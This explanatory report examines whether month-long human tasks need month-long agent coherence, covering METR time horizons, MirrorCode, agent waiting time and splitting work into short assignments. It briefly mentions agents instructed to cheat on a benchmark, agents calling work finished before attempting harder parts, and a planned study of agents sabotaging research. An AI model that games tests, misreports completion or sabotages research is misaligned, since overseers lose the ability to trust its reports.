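# Whether month-long human tasks require month-long agent coherence

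## Human working time, agent running time and coherence

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to work through a task over many steps. Researchers often rate agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. The best-known rating is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person working without AI.

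METR counts 167 working hours as one month, so an agent with a one-month time horizon would succeed about half the time at jobs that take a professional that long. Readers could mistake a one-month time horizon for the ability to work alone for a month without losing track of the task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review found that people often misinterpret METR's chart of time horizons because its underlying measures are complex.

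If a month-long human task requires the worker to understand it continuously for the whole month, agents that lose track of a task after a few hours are far from being able to do it, however capable they are over short periods. The same agents may be quite close if someone can divide the work into short pieces, check each piece and pass on written notes.

### Four lengths of time

Suppose a firm wants an old payroll program rewritten in a modern programming language, and a competent engineer would need 167 hours to do it. That is the job's human task time: one work-month. The firm gives the job to an agent, which finishes in 20 hours by the clock. That is the run time. (The numbers here are only for illustration.)

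The agent splits those 20 hours of work on the payroll job into ten sessions of two hours each. A session is a stretch of work from a fresh start to an end or a reset. The resets are needed because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. At each reset, the agent writes down what it has done and stops, and a fresh instance of the same model reads the notes and carries on.

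Coherence is harder to quantify, and the figure of 167 hours does not show how long it will last. An agent is coherent for as long as its actions stay consistent with one evolving understanding of the goal and the plan. It can drop a plan for a good reason and remain coherent, but not if it later forgets the reason and picks the plan up again. In the payroll job, the agent might lose coherence an hour into a single session and start repeating a repair that has already failed. Coherence might also last across all the sessions, if the notes are good enough that the tenth instance still respects a design decision made by the first.

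Press coverage tends to conflate human working time, agent running time and coherence. Goldman's Fortune article *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026) reported that the coding startup Cursor had used hundreds of agents to build a web browser over a week, without human intervention. She wrote that AI's attention span, or "horizon", had grown from a few seconds in early ChatGPT models to minutes and then hours. The article presents the week-long browser project as the next step in that progression.

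METR's chart shows roughly a rise from seconds to hours, but it measures human working time. Cursor's week was clock time for a group of agents, which the company had divided into planners, workers and judges. By the article's estimate, the project could have taken a human team months. So the week was neither the human task time nor the time any single agent had to stay coherent. Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that the length of a task, together with a system's ability to finish it autonomously and coherently, is a "very good indicator" of how intelligent and general the system is. He may well be right, but he speaks of task length and coherence as if one came with the other.

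### How METR computes a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning research. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. A mid-sized one, writing a short program to convert data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. A program scores every result, so no person has to judge the quality of the work.

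METR then hired professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and timed them doing the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human task time is the geometric mean of its successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For the 21 tasks without timed attempts, the researchers used their own estimates.

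Next, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each agent the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human task time. The other two numbers, h and β, are the values that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

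An agent can sometimes complete tasks longer than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If we take a factor of five, the formula gives a β of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms). An agent with that slope and a 40-hour horizon would have somewhat under a one in four chance of completing a 167-hour task, provided the curve keeps its shape at that length.

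A model may reliably succeed at some tasks near its time horizon and reliably fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take humans the same time can evidently differ a great deal in how difficult they are for a model.

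The formula does not include the agent's running time. METR caps the time and the amount of text an agent may use in a run, but within those limits, an agent that finishes in ten minutes and one that needs all day get the same horizon if they succeed at the same tasks. The formula does not include coherence either, so a lack of coherence affects the horizon only when it causes an agent to fail a task.

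Some evidence on how often that happened in earlier models comes from Kwa and colleagues, who read the records of 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating actions that had already failed, and o1 only twice. Faulty reasoning accounted for six of GPT-4's failures and seven of o1's, and abandoning the task too early accounted for eight and 16 respectively. An agent stuck in a loop has lost track of what it has tried, which is a loss of coherence, so part of the growth in horizons over that period probably came from better coherence. Kwa and colleagues also credit logical reasoning and tool use. The samples are small, though, and o1's failures came on harder tasks, so the counts do not show what share of the growth each factor explains.

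### What counts as one long task

METR says that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI spends on it or how long an agent can act autonomously. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, made the same point in a note that METR published in January 2026, describing the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

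Labour is serial when each hour builds on the one before it, so that adding workers would not get it done sooner. METR tries to count only serial labour. It treats solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. It treats a search for a few facts in ten million words of text the same way, since many people, or many parallel calls to a model, could each take a portion. Its example of serial labour is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

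But the rule excludes only work that anyone could split trivially into unrelated pieces. Most large projects fall between the thousand problems and the stubborn bug. The parts of the payroll program are related, but a good software architect could divide it into modules, define the format in which they exchange data, and give each one to a different engineer. This takes skill, so the split is not trivial and the job still counts as 167 hours under METR's rule. The architect might have to keep the whole program in mind for a month, but the engineers who write the modules would not. A task can therefore count as long for METR even if most of the people or agents who do it need to stay coherent for only a short time.

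"Serial" therefore describes how the timed humans worked better than it describes the tasks themselves. One person did the job, one hour after another, because METR set up the timing that way. The time horizon was never designed to test whether the job had to be done like this. Even the debugging case is less clear-cut than it looks, because a careful written log could supply at least some of the knowledge of earlier attempts that the debugger needs.

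Human task times also depend on who does the task. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, much as a new hire or a freelance contractor would. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If the same ratio held for large projects, which is far from certain, a month of a contractor's work would take a maintainer between nine and 33 hours. Much of a long human task time would then be spent getting to know the project, and an agent that starts afresh many times may have to repeat some of that learning at every start.

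### Ngo's t-AGI

The idea of comparing AI with people who have limited time is older than METR's chart, and Kwa and colleagues credit it to the researcher Richard Ngo. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, as a matter of degree. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at answering questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI at sitting an exam or writing a short article. For a one-month AGI, Ngo's examples included founding a startup, supervising a large project and writing a new operating system.

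The time t measures only how long the humans work. Ngo deliberately set aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long, and he explained in the discussion below his post that he wanted to compare what AIs can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a bounded amount. He also treated the number of people as a separate variable, defining a "(t,n)-AGI" as one that beats any group of n people who work together for time t. A thousand people with an hour each are therefore a different benchmark from one person with a thousand hours, a distinction that anticipates METR's rule about the thousand problems.

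Ngo was less careful about coherence. He called coherence over time a very difficult problem that people still struggle with, and a major bottleneck for language models, because the longer a model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training. When a commenter asked when agents would act coherently towards goals over several days, Ngo based his answer on t. He treated existing systems as one-second AGIs, put a day at roughly 10,000 seconds, guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, and arrived at six or seven years. He called the estimate very haphazard. For this report's question, its weakness is that it assumes an AI that matches a person's day of work must itself stay coherent for a day.

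The same post gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Some projects take people much longer than a year, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, but Ngo thought that one could nearly always break them into subtasks that do not require the full context, so his scale stops at about a year. He did not explain why this would work for a project of many years but not for a project of one month. Perhaps finding the right subtasks is the hard part, especially in mathematics, but that difficulty need not grow in proportion to the project's length.

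Another commenter argued that the kind of work matters more than how long it takes. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person about a month, and he expected AI to manage it soon. He contrasted this with spending a month designing a new kind of lidar, a device that measures distance with laser light, during which an engineer builds up a web of concepts that exist nowhere else. In 2023 he thought language models would not be able to do this without new algorithms. Ngo replied that writing a summary as good as an expert's month of work would also require exploring a web of connected ideas. He granted that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise assume.

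Ngo and the commenter disagreed about how much human task time alone predicts. Measured horizons partly support Ngo, since success falls fairly regularly as tasks get longer. But GPT-5 always solved a third of two-hour tasks and never solved another third, which is closer to the commenter's view.

### Where measured horizons stand

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% time horizon of two seconds, and o3, from early 2025, reached about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated from these and other models that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They projected that horizons would pass one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continued.

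Time horizons have since grown faster. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in late 2025, had a horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take that number literally. Its interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved nearly every task in the collection, leaving few that could be used to locate its limit. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

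*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026, uses a new collection of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a report by The Information, gives the main figures: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on a small set of tasks that call for judgment.

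A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's previous update, had already estimated the same rate, compared with 3.3-fold per year under the older seven-month estimate. Growing from 40 hours to 167 hours takes just over two doublings, which would take seven to eight months at the current pace. The best models would then reach a one-month horizon during 2027, well before the earliest date in the original paper.

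The rate at which time horizons grow is more certain than the length of any single horizon. Most of the human task times in the new collection are estimates, as Faisal notes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. With a systematic error of that size, a horizon measured at 40 hours, or one work week, could really be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

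Multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without the usual assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Difficulty therefore rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in time. The usual assumption held up fairly well outside the two-to-30-minute range, but nobody yet knows whether it holds between a week and a month.

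All these figures also depend on the kind of work. In his January note Kwa reported that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The gap is too large for errors in timing to explain. But the internal figures come from messier tasks that employees set in the course of their work, and the lower horizons could just as easily reflect vague instructions or missing background as a failure to stay coherent.

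## How much faster agents work, and when they must wait

In the payroll example, an agent needed 20 hours to do a job that would take an engineer 167. For a single agent, a simple formula connects the two figures:

run time = human task time / speed ratio + waiting time

The speed ratio is how many times faster than a person the agent works when nothing is holding it up. During waiting time, the agent can do nothing until something else finishes, such as a slow test. Suppose tests took up four of the 20 hours. The agent then did the rest of the work in 16 hours, at a speed ratio of about 10. A model that was twice as fast would cut the run to 12 hours rather than 10, because the tests would still take four. (This simplifies a little. The engineer would also have sat through some tests, so part of the 167 hours is waiting too.)

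Agents are several times faster than people mainly because they take fewer actions, according to METR. They can often write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up by trial and revision, and they have less to look up. Many agents also produce code faster than a programmer. METR does not publish exact times because they vary greatly with the setup and the company that runs the model.

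METR's comparison covers only successful attempts, but failed ones take time too. If the payroll agent succeeds on half its attempts, it will need two on average, or 40 hours, which halves its effective speed. Even this estimate assumes that someone notices each failure and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. Retrying would not help on tasks that a model always fails, as GPT-5 did on some tasks near its horizon.

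Long reasoning also slows agents down, and some models reason at much greater length than others. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks, Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro each passed 43.4% at their maximum effort settings. Opus 5.5 wrote 21.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) and has a listed run time of 177 hours, compared with 8.5 million tokens and 61 hours for Kimi. GPT-6 Astra passed almost as many tasks with only 5.1 million tokens but took 80 hours, longer than Kimi, so the amount of text only partly explains run time. A speed ratio therefore applies only to a particular model, setup and kind of task.

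### MirrorCode

Estimating a speed ratio for month-long work requires a task of that length that an agent has finished. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, has a few candidates. In each task, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages.

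The agent gets the program's documentation and some example tests. It can run the original with any input and see the output, but it has no internet access. Its own version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. On average 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent cannot pass by storing the right answers to the ones it has seen. Its version is scored on a separate system without the original program, which stops the agent from passing off the original's output as its own. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

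Many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 of computing per task, even for jobs that would take a person weeks. In the original MirrorCode experiments, agents could use a billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, and there was no time limit.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the scores at launch, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. According to the article, no model solved any of the largest tasks. Yet Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the researchers as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. The two accounts may apply different standards. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test, but the researchers also call it a success when a program comes very close.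 By the strict standard, at least one run succeeded on 17 of the 25 programs, and on four more the best run passed over 99% of the tests.

The clearest example of a speed ratio comes from gotree, a toolkit for handling evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. At 40 hours a week, the human estimate is 80 to 680 hours, or roughly half a work-month to four work-months, so the agent was about 6 to 49 times faster. The 14 hours include any time the agent spent waiting for tests, so the model's own working speed must have been somewhat higher.

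Strictly speaking, gotree remains unsolved. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an edge case in a niche command for date annotations. A client who had ordered the program would probably accept it and report the bug.

The human estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's lead developer, said in an Epoch AI podcast recorded before the full release that such estimates were guesses not based on data. He guessed that another program of about 16,000 lines, which converts formatted text into web pages, would take several weeks, and he called that guess "extremely speculative".

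Memorisation may also have made the agent faster. All the programs are open source, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents had rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that did not pass. It concluded that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them. Even a partial memory of gotree could inflate the speed ratio, because the model would have less to work out about how the program is organised.

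MirrorCode suits agents in other ways too. Adamczewski pointed out that an agent can more or less track its progress because it can check its output against the original at any time. He said this helped agents keep working through many times the text that fits in one context window. They did this through compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the record with a summary. The work is also easy to divide because a program like gotree has separate commands. Agents may have a much lower speed ratio on work with vaguer goals.

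Even so, gotree is a plausible example of a month-long human task that required an agent to stay coherent for only 14 hours.

### The 19-day run

Another MirrorCode run lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Neither the benchmark's web page nor Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced it, identifies the program or gives the outcome. The run is therefore evidence that an agent can keep going for 19 days, but not that it can do useful work in that time.

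If the run succeeded, its speed ratio was probably low. The agent ran for 19 days, which is 456 hours or 2.7 work-months, and Epoch AI estimates that the hardest programs would take a person weeks to months. An engineer who needed three months would work about 500 hours, only slightly more than the agent did. But an agent can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so even if it is no faster than a person, it finishes in about a quarter of the calendar time, provided it never has to wait for anyone.

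The run may have taken so long because the agent spent much of its time waiting for slow tests or slow model responses. The run cost less than $6 an hour, compared with about $18 for gotree, and cost depends on how much text the model reads and writes. But a cheaper model would also lower the hourly cost.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard would cut such a run short, because it now allows agents up to 10 billion tokens but only seven days per attempt. It includes only the 15 medium and large programs, mostly in two programming languages each. Seven days is 168 hours, almost exactly one work-month. At the speed ratios estimated for gotree, an agent could do between 960 and about 8,200 hours of human work in that time, so the limit should rarely matter. At a speed ratio of one, it could do only one work-month. For slow runs, the leaderboard therefore tests speed as well as ability, and an agent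 may fail without having lost track of the project.

### How long agents run in ordinary use

Most people leave an agent alone for far less than 14 hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

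Anthropic compares these turns, which then lasted about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, but still concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. That may be true, but the difference in speed between agents and people explains much of the gap. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour human task in about 43 minutes. The longest turns may therefore include tasks close to the model's limit, while the median turn would correspond to about five minutes of human work.

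Agents also stop because they need something from a person. When Claude stopped itself, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a request, 12% to ask for missing passwords or other access, and 11% to get approval. How long each wait lasts depends on the user, and the agent may then continue the same task, so a short turn doesn't show that the agent could no longer work coherently.

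Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, with around 10 actions in each and sometimes more than 100. Experts in the subject got about 12 actions per request and novices about five, so run length partly reflects who is giving the instructions. The study left out non-interactive use, where no user is present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The longest runs are probably in that group.

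OpenAI's data on its coding agent, Codex, show people giving it larger tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users who had requested at least one task of more than eight human hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. That share reached 25.6%, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). A model estimated the human hours, so those figures are less reliable than METR's timed attempts. At gotree's speed ratios, an agent would take about 10 to 80 minutes to do an eight-hour task.

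Some of OpenAI's run-time figures look much longer. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a commentary with the same title as the paper, reports that the median OpenAI worker using Codex had agents do 2.5 hours of work on June 11, 2026. At the 99th percentile the figure was 71 hours, which would take at least three agents running at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* confirms that the heaviest users spread their work over many parallel agents. The 71 hours are a sum of separate turns, any of which may have been short.

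### Waiting for tests, experiments and people

Even when nobody interrupts an agent, the model may be idle for most of a run. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which agents added 11 features to his phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. The model was working for 26% of that time. About a third of the night was spent on tests that imitate a user operating the app, and another third on checks and video recordings in a simulated phone. By the conversion formula, a model twice as fast would have saved less than two hours, and even with an infinitely fast model the run would have taken nearly 11 hours.

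Fixing mistakes added to the waiting. Two AI reviewers checked each feature and found 127 problems, of which about 36 were real bugs. The reviews took only a few minutes per feature, but the agent had to rerun tests after each fix, and these repairs took a third of the night. Blahunka had already cut the full set of user tests from 875 seconds to 375, but the agents ran it 20 times and ran parts of it another 191 times. He then had two agents work on different features at once and removed some of the repeated testing, and the next run produced twice as many features.

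This was one developer's app, and tests of a phone app are unusually slow. The night's 47 runs of simpler tests, which check pieces of code without opening the app, took 13 minutes in total. An agent working on a program like gotree might wait much less.

Other waits last for days. An AI model may take a week to train, and a colleague may take as long to reply to a question. Such steps set a minimum for a project's elapsed time, however fast the agent is. For example, when METR tests a new model, it needs about 1,000 agent runs, which should finish in around a day. But the process typically takes at least one to two weeks, because the systems that run the tasks break down and people have to review suspicious results.

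Kwa (2026) explored where this could lead in a role-play at METR, so the results are guesses rather than measurements. Three researchers spent two hours acting out two working days as if they had agents with a 200-hour time horizon while everyone else still had the technology of February 2026. Kwa, as game master, judged whether the imaginary agents succeeded. Most players guessed that they had worked three to five times faster than with real agents, whose horizon was about 12 hours. Taking the lower guess, Kwa estimated that the speedup grows roughly as the time horizon to the power of 0.39, so doubling the horizon would make a researcher only about 30% faster.

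The players tried to schedule long, well-defined jobs overnight, when Kwa thought agents might do work that would take a human 200 hours. Over the 16 hours from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m., that would be a speed ratio of about 12, which is within the range for gotree. During the day, the players were busy working out what their agents had produced.

Kwa also sketched a timetable for a future study of whether groups of agents could sabotage research. The study would take about 42 days but need only about eight hours of agent work, not counting the experiments themselves. An agent would write the software for the experiments in three hours, a job that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. The study would then wait 10 days for access to an unreleased model and 10 days for other models to be trained, with some overlap, and later 14 days for an AI company to review the findings. Forty-two days is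 about 1,000 hours, so even an infinitely fast agent would shorten the study by less than 1%.

People could shorten some of these waits. Kwa expects competition to push some organisations into faster reviews and experiments. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, suggested that agents could predict a reviewer's comments or the results of a survey, so researchers could improve a report before sending it out. The real comments or results would still take as long to arrive, and a wrong prediction could mean redoing some of the work.

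An agent does not have to run while it waits. A language model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness (the software around the model that supplies its tools and records) sends it the whole record of the session at each step. If the harness stops an agent when a ten-day experiment begins and restarts it when the results arrive, the wait adds nothing to the agent's run time or to the record it must read. Staying coherent across a ten-day wait therefore need not be harder than across a ten-second one, unless someone has changed the project in the meantime.

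Some harnesses waste tokens while an agent waits. In Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, engineers at a software company describe a Codex agent that was waiting for other agents to finish. The harness restarted the model 173 times in 48 minutes instead of letting it pause, and each time the model reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens. The engineers calculated that an hour of waiting used 83 to 188 million tokens, when half a million could have been enough. Every unnecessary check also adds to the record, so the agent fills its context window sooner.

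Agents seem to do well at some jobs that are mostly waiting. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% when writing the code that serves finished models to users.

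## Splitting a month of work into short assignments

In the gotree run, speed alone reduced a job of weeks or months to 14 hours. An agent that cannot stay coherent that long might still manage the job if someone split it into shorter assignments.

A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, takes this idea to its limit. If an agent can do any job that takes a person T hours, and a coordinator can cut any project into T-hour jobs, together they can do projects of any length. Once agents reached the right T, their time horizon on well-specified work would rise sharply, because a year-long project would just be a longer list of jobs. The reader weakly guessed that eight hours would be enough for most tasks, leaving aside projects that need a lot of computing power, and found it hard to imagine a week-long piece of work that nobody could break up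 into days.

The payroll program splits into 21 eight-hour jobs. The coordinator can also be an agent, and it doesn't need to plan the whole project in detail. It could split the work into ten parts and give each part to another coordinator, which splits it into ten again. Three rounds of this produce 1,000 jobs without any coordinator writing more than ten assignments. That is 8,000 hours of work, which would take one person about four years.

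The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but they are demanding. Somebody has to divide the project before work begins, and the best way to divide it may become clear only halfway through. Each assignment must also make sense to a worker who knows little about the rest. An agent writing the overtime module may need only the pay rules and the data format, but an agent looking for the cause of a wrong total may need to understand the whole program. The results also have to fit together. If the tax module rounds every amount to the nearest cent and the pension module rounds only the total, both can pass their own tests and the payslips will still be wrong.

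An agent with a 50% time horizon of T hours is also far from able to do every T-hour job. GPT-5, for example, consistently failed some tasks near its horizon. Suppose an agent could never do 5% of eight-hour jobs. Only about a third of projects the size of the payroll program would contain none of those jobs (0.95^21 ≈ 0.34). In the rest, the coordinator would have to divide the work differently or leave those jobs to a person.

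### Greenblatt's two software projects

Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), by Ryan Greenblatt, gives some evidence that agents can already do months of work this way. Greenblatt had written a harness that, by his description, mostly just splits tasks among agents. He gave it two software projects that he thought would each take people three to 30 years of work. He chose projects on which an agent could check its progress easily and cheaply.

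He estimates that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work. That is a lot for an almost unattended system, but it is at most a third of either project and possibly less than 1%. In one project, the agents were trying to match a large commercial program. They equalled or nearly equalled it in some respects but left bugs and missing features. The other project seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. The code was low quality in both projects.

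Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, how to measure progress and what infrastructure to use, and he could reuse much of it for other tasks. He also had to step in during the runs, because the agents set poor priorities and tended to call the work finished before they had attempted the harder improvements. He reminded them which measures mattered, told them to keep going and repeated his instruction to clean up their code. The agents' poor choices did little lasting damage, because they could keep working and improve on those choices later.

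Most of these lapses concern the project as a whole. Deciding what to do next, or whether the work is finished, takes some grasp of the overall goal, and the agents evidently didn't have enough, though they may not have needed much more. Greenblatt noticed that people who knew little about a project could often spot the agents' mistakes, and he expected large benefits from 15 minutes of human advice for each day the agents ran. If he is right, a person could supply much of the missing coherence through brief advice, although he found that the agents were not very good at taking it.

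Greenblatt did not disclose what the projects were, so no one else can check the figure of 3 to 12 months, but it fits his wider estimate. He thought the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and that a factor of well over 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of four. For Opus 4.6, whose horizon on METR's tasks is about 12 hours, a factor of 20 gives about 240 hours, or 1.4 work-months.

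For the end of 2026, Greenblatt forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A reader pointed out that simple splitting does not explain such a wide gap. If a project consisted of independent jobs that all carried the same small risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be only about 6.6 times the 90% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.58). The reader suggested that some projects include a part that calls for ideas or taste, and that agents fail there. Greenblatt agreed that some of the tasks have a part that AIs tend to find hard. So the projects an agent finishes may be the ones in which it can do every part.

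### The decomposed time horizon

Another commenter questioned whether the agents had a long horizon at all. The commenter argued that an AI system with an unlimited computing budget should be compared with an unlimited supply of people who each work on the project for only T hours. The decomposed time horizon is the shortest T at which those people, working in sequence or in parallel, could do what the AI does. By that measure, the commenter thought, projects that would take one person months or a year might have a horizon of a few days or a week.

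Rebuilding an existing program, as in MirrorCode, splits well into short assignments. A newcomer can pick one failing test, look at how the original program behaves, write the missing code and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. Someone could reliably make progress this way in a few days and then leave, and enough people working in turn would finish the program. The search for security flaws also splits well, since people can look in different places and then concentrate on the most promising leads.

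The commenter expected such a giant team to make a huge number of mistakes in anything the tests did not cover, and to write hard-to-maintain code. AI systems that rebuild programs seemed to fail in roughly the same way. The low quality of Greenblatt's code fits this description, although a single agent with poor taste might write similar code.

Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that the decomposed horizon was only a few days, but he objected to allowing unlimited people. A large enough crowd could write programs at random until one passed the tests, so every task with good tests would have a horizon of minutes. He proposed capping total labour at about 100 times what the task normally requires. An AI with a decomposed horizon of one week would have a 50% chance of matching a team that stayed under the cap and replaced each member after a week. For the payroll program, the cap would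 be 16,700 hours, enough for about 2,000 people to spend a day each.

He also doubted that human teams would remain a good guide, because AIs might soon become unusually good at leaving notes for other instances and at picking up a project from limited information. He thought they were already extremely good, compared with people, at absorbing the state of a complex project from a reasonably clear write-up. If a person needs three days to contribute to a project because they spend the first two reading, the decomposed horizon is three days. But an agent that reads the same material in minutes might need to stay coherent for the equivalent of only one day.

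Greenblatt and the commenter also explained the agents' success differently. Greenblatt stresses that when tasks are easy to check, developers can train models on them and agents can test and repair their own work as they go. The commenter thought agents succeeded at the longest tasks mainly because those tasks are easy to divide and delegate. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a program with a thousand tests is easy to check and also easy to divide into a thousand assignments. Software built around complex algorithms would help separate them, since it can have good tests and still, as Greenblatt notes, be much harder to build step by step. If agents did far worse on it than on other well-tested software, the commenter's explanation would look stronger.

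How far a task can be split depends on how much work the splitting wastes. The commenter guessed that the waste might be modest for tasks like Greenblatt's, even with fairly short stints. By contrast, the commenter said, earlier experiments had used far shorter stints on problems that were harder to divide.

### Programming in ten-minute stints

Those experiments belong to a line of research called factored cognition, on whether people or machines can solve hard problems by repeatedly breaking them into self-contained questions. Someone who has never seen the original problem should be able to answer each question. In 2018 the research nonprofit Ought was testing the idea with human volunteers. Its main software made them work through a tree of questions and answers, but Ought's *Progress update* (2018) also describes a simpler program called Relay, which let them find their own ways to divide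 a problem.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes a relay experiment that ran from September to November 2018. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem and then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

One puzzle suited to this game is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes. A good programmer might make almost no progress in ten minutes but solve it in an afternoon. One approach is to sort the digits of every cube, so that cubes made of the same digits get the same label, and then look for a label that occurs five times. Once a player has written that down, the next one can program the sorting without knowing its purpose, but somebody first has to have the idea within ten minutes of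 seeing the problem.

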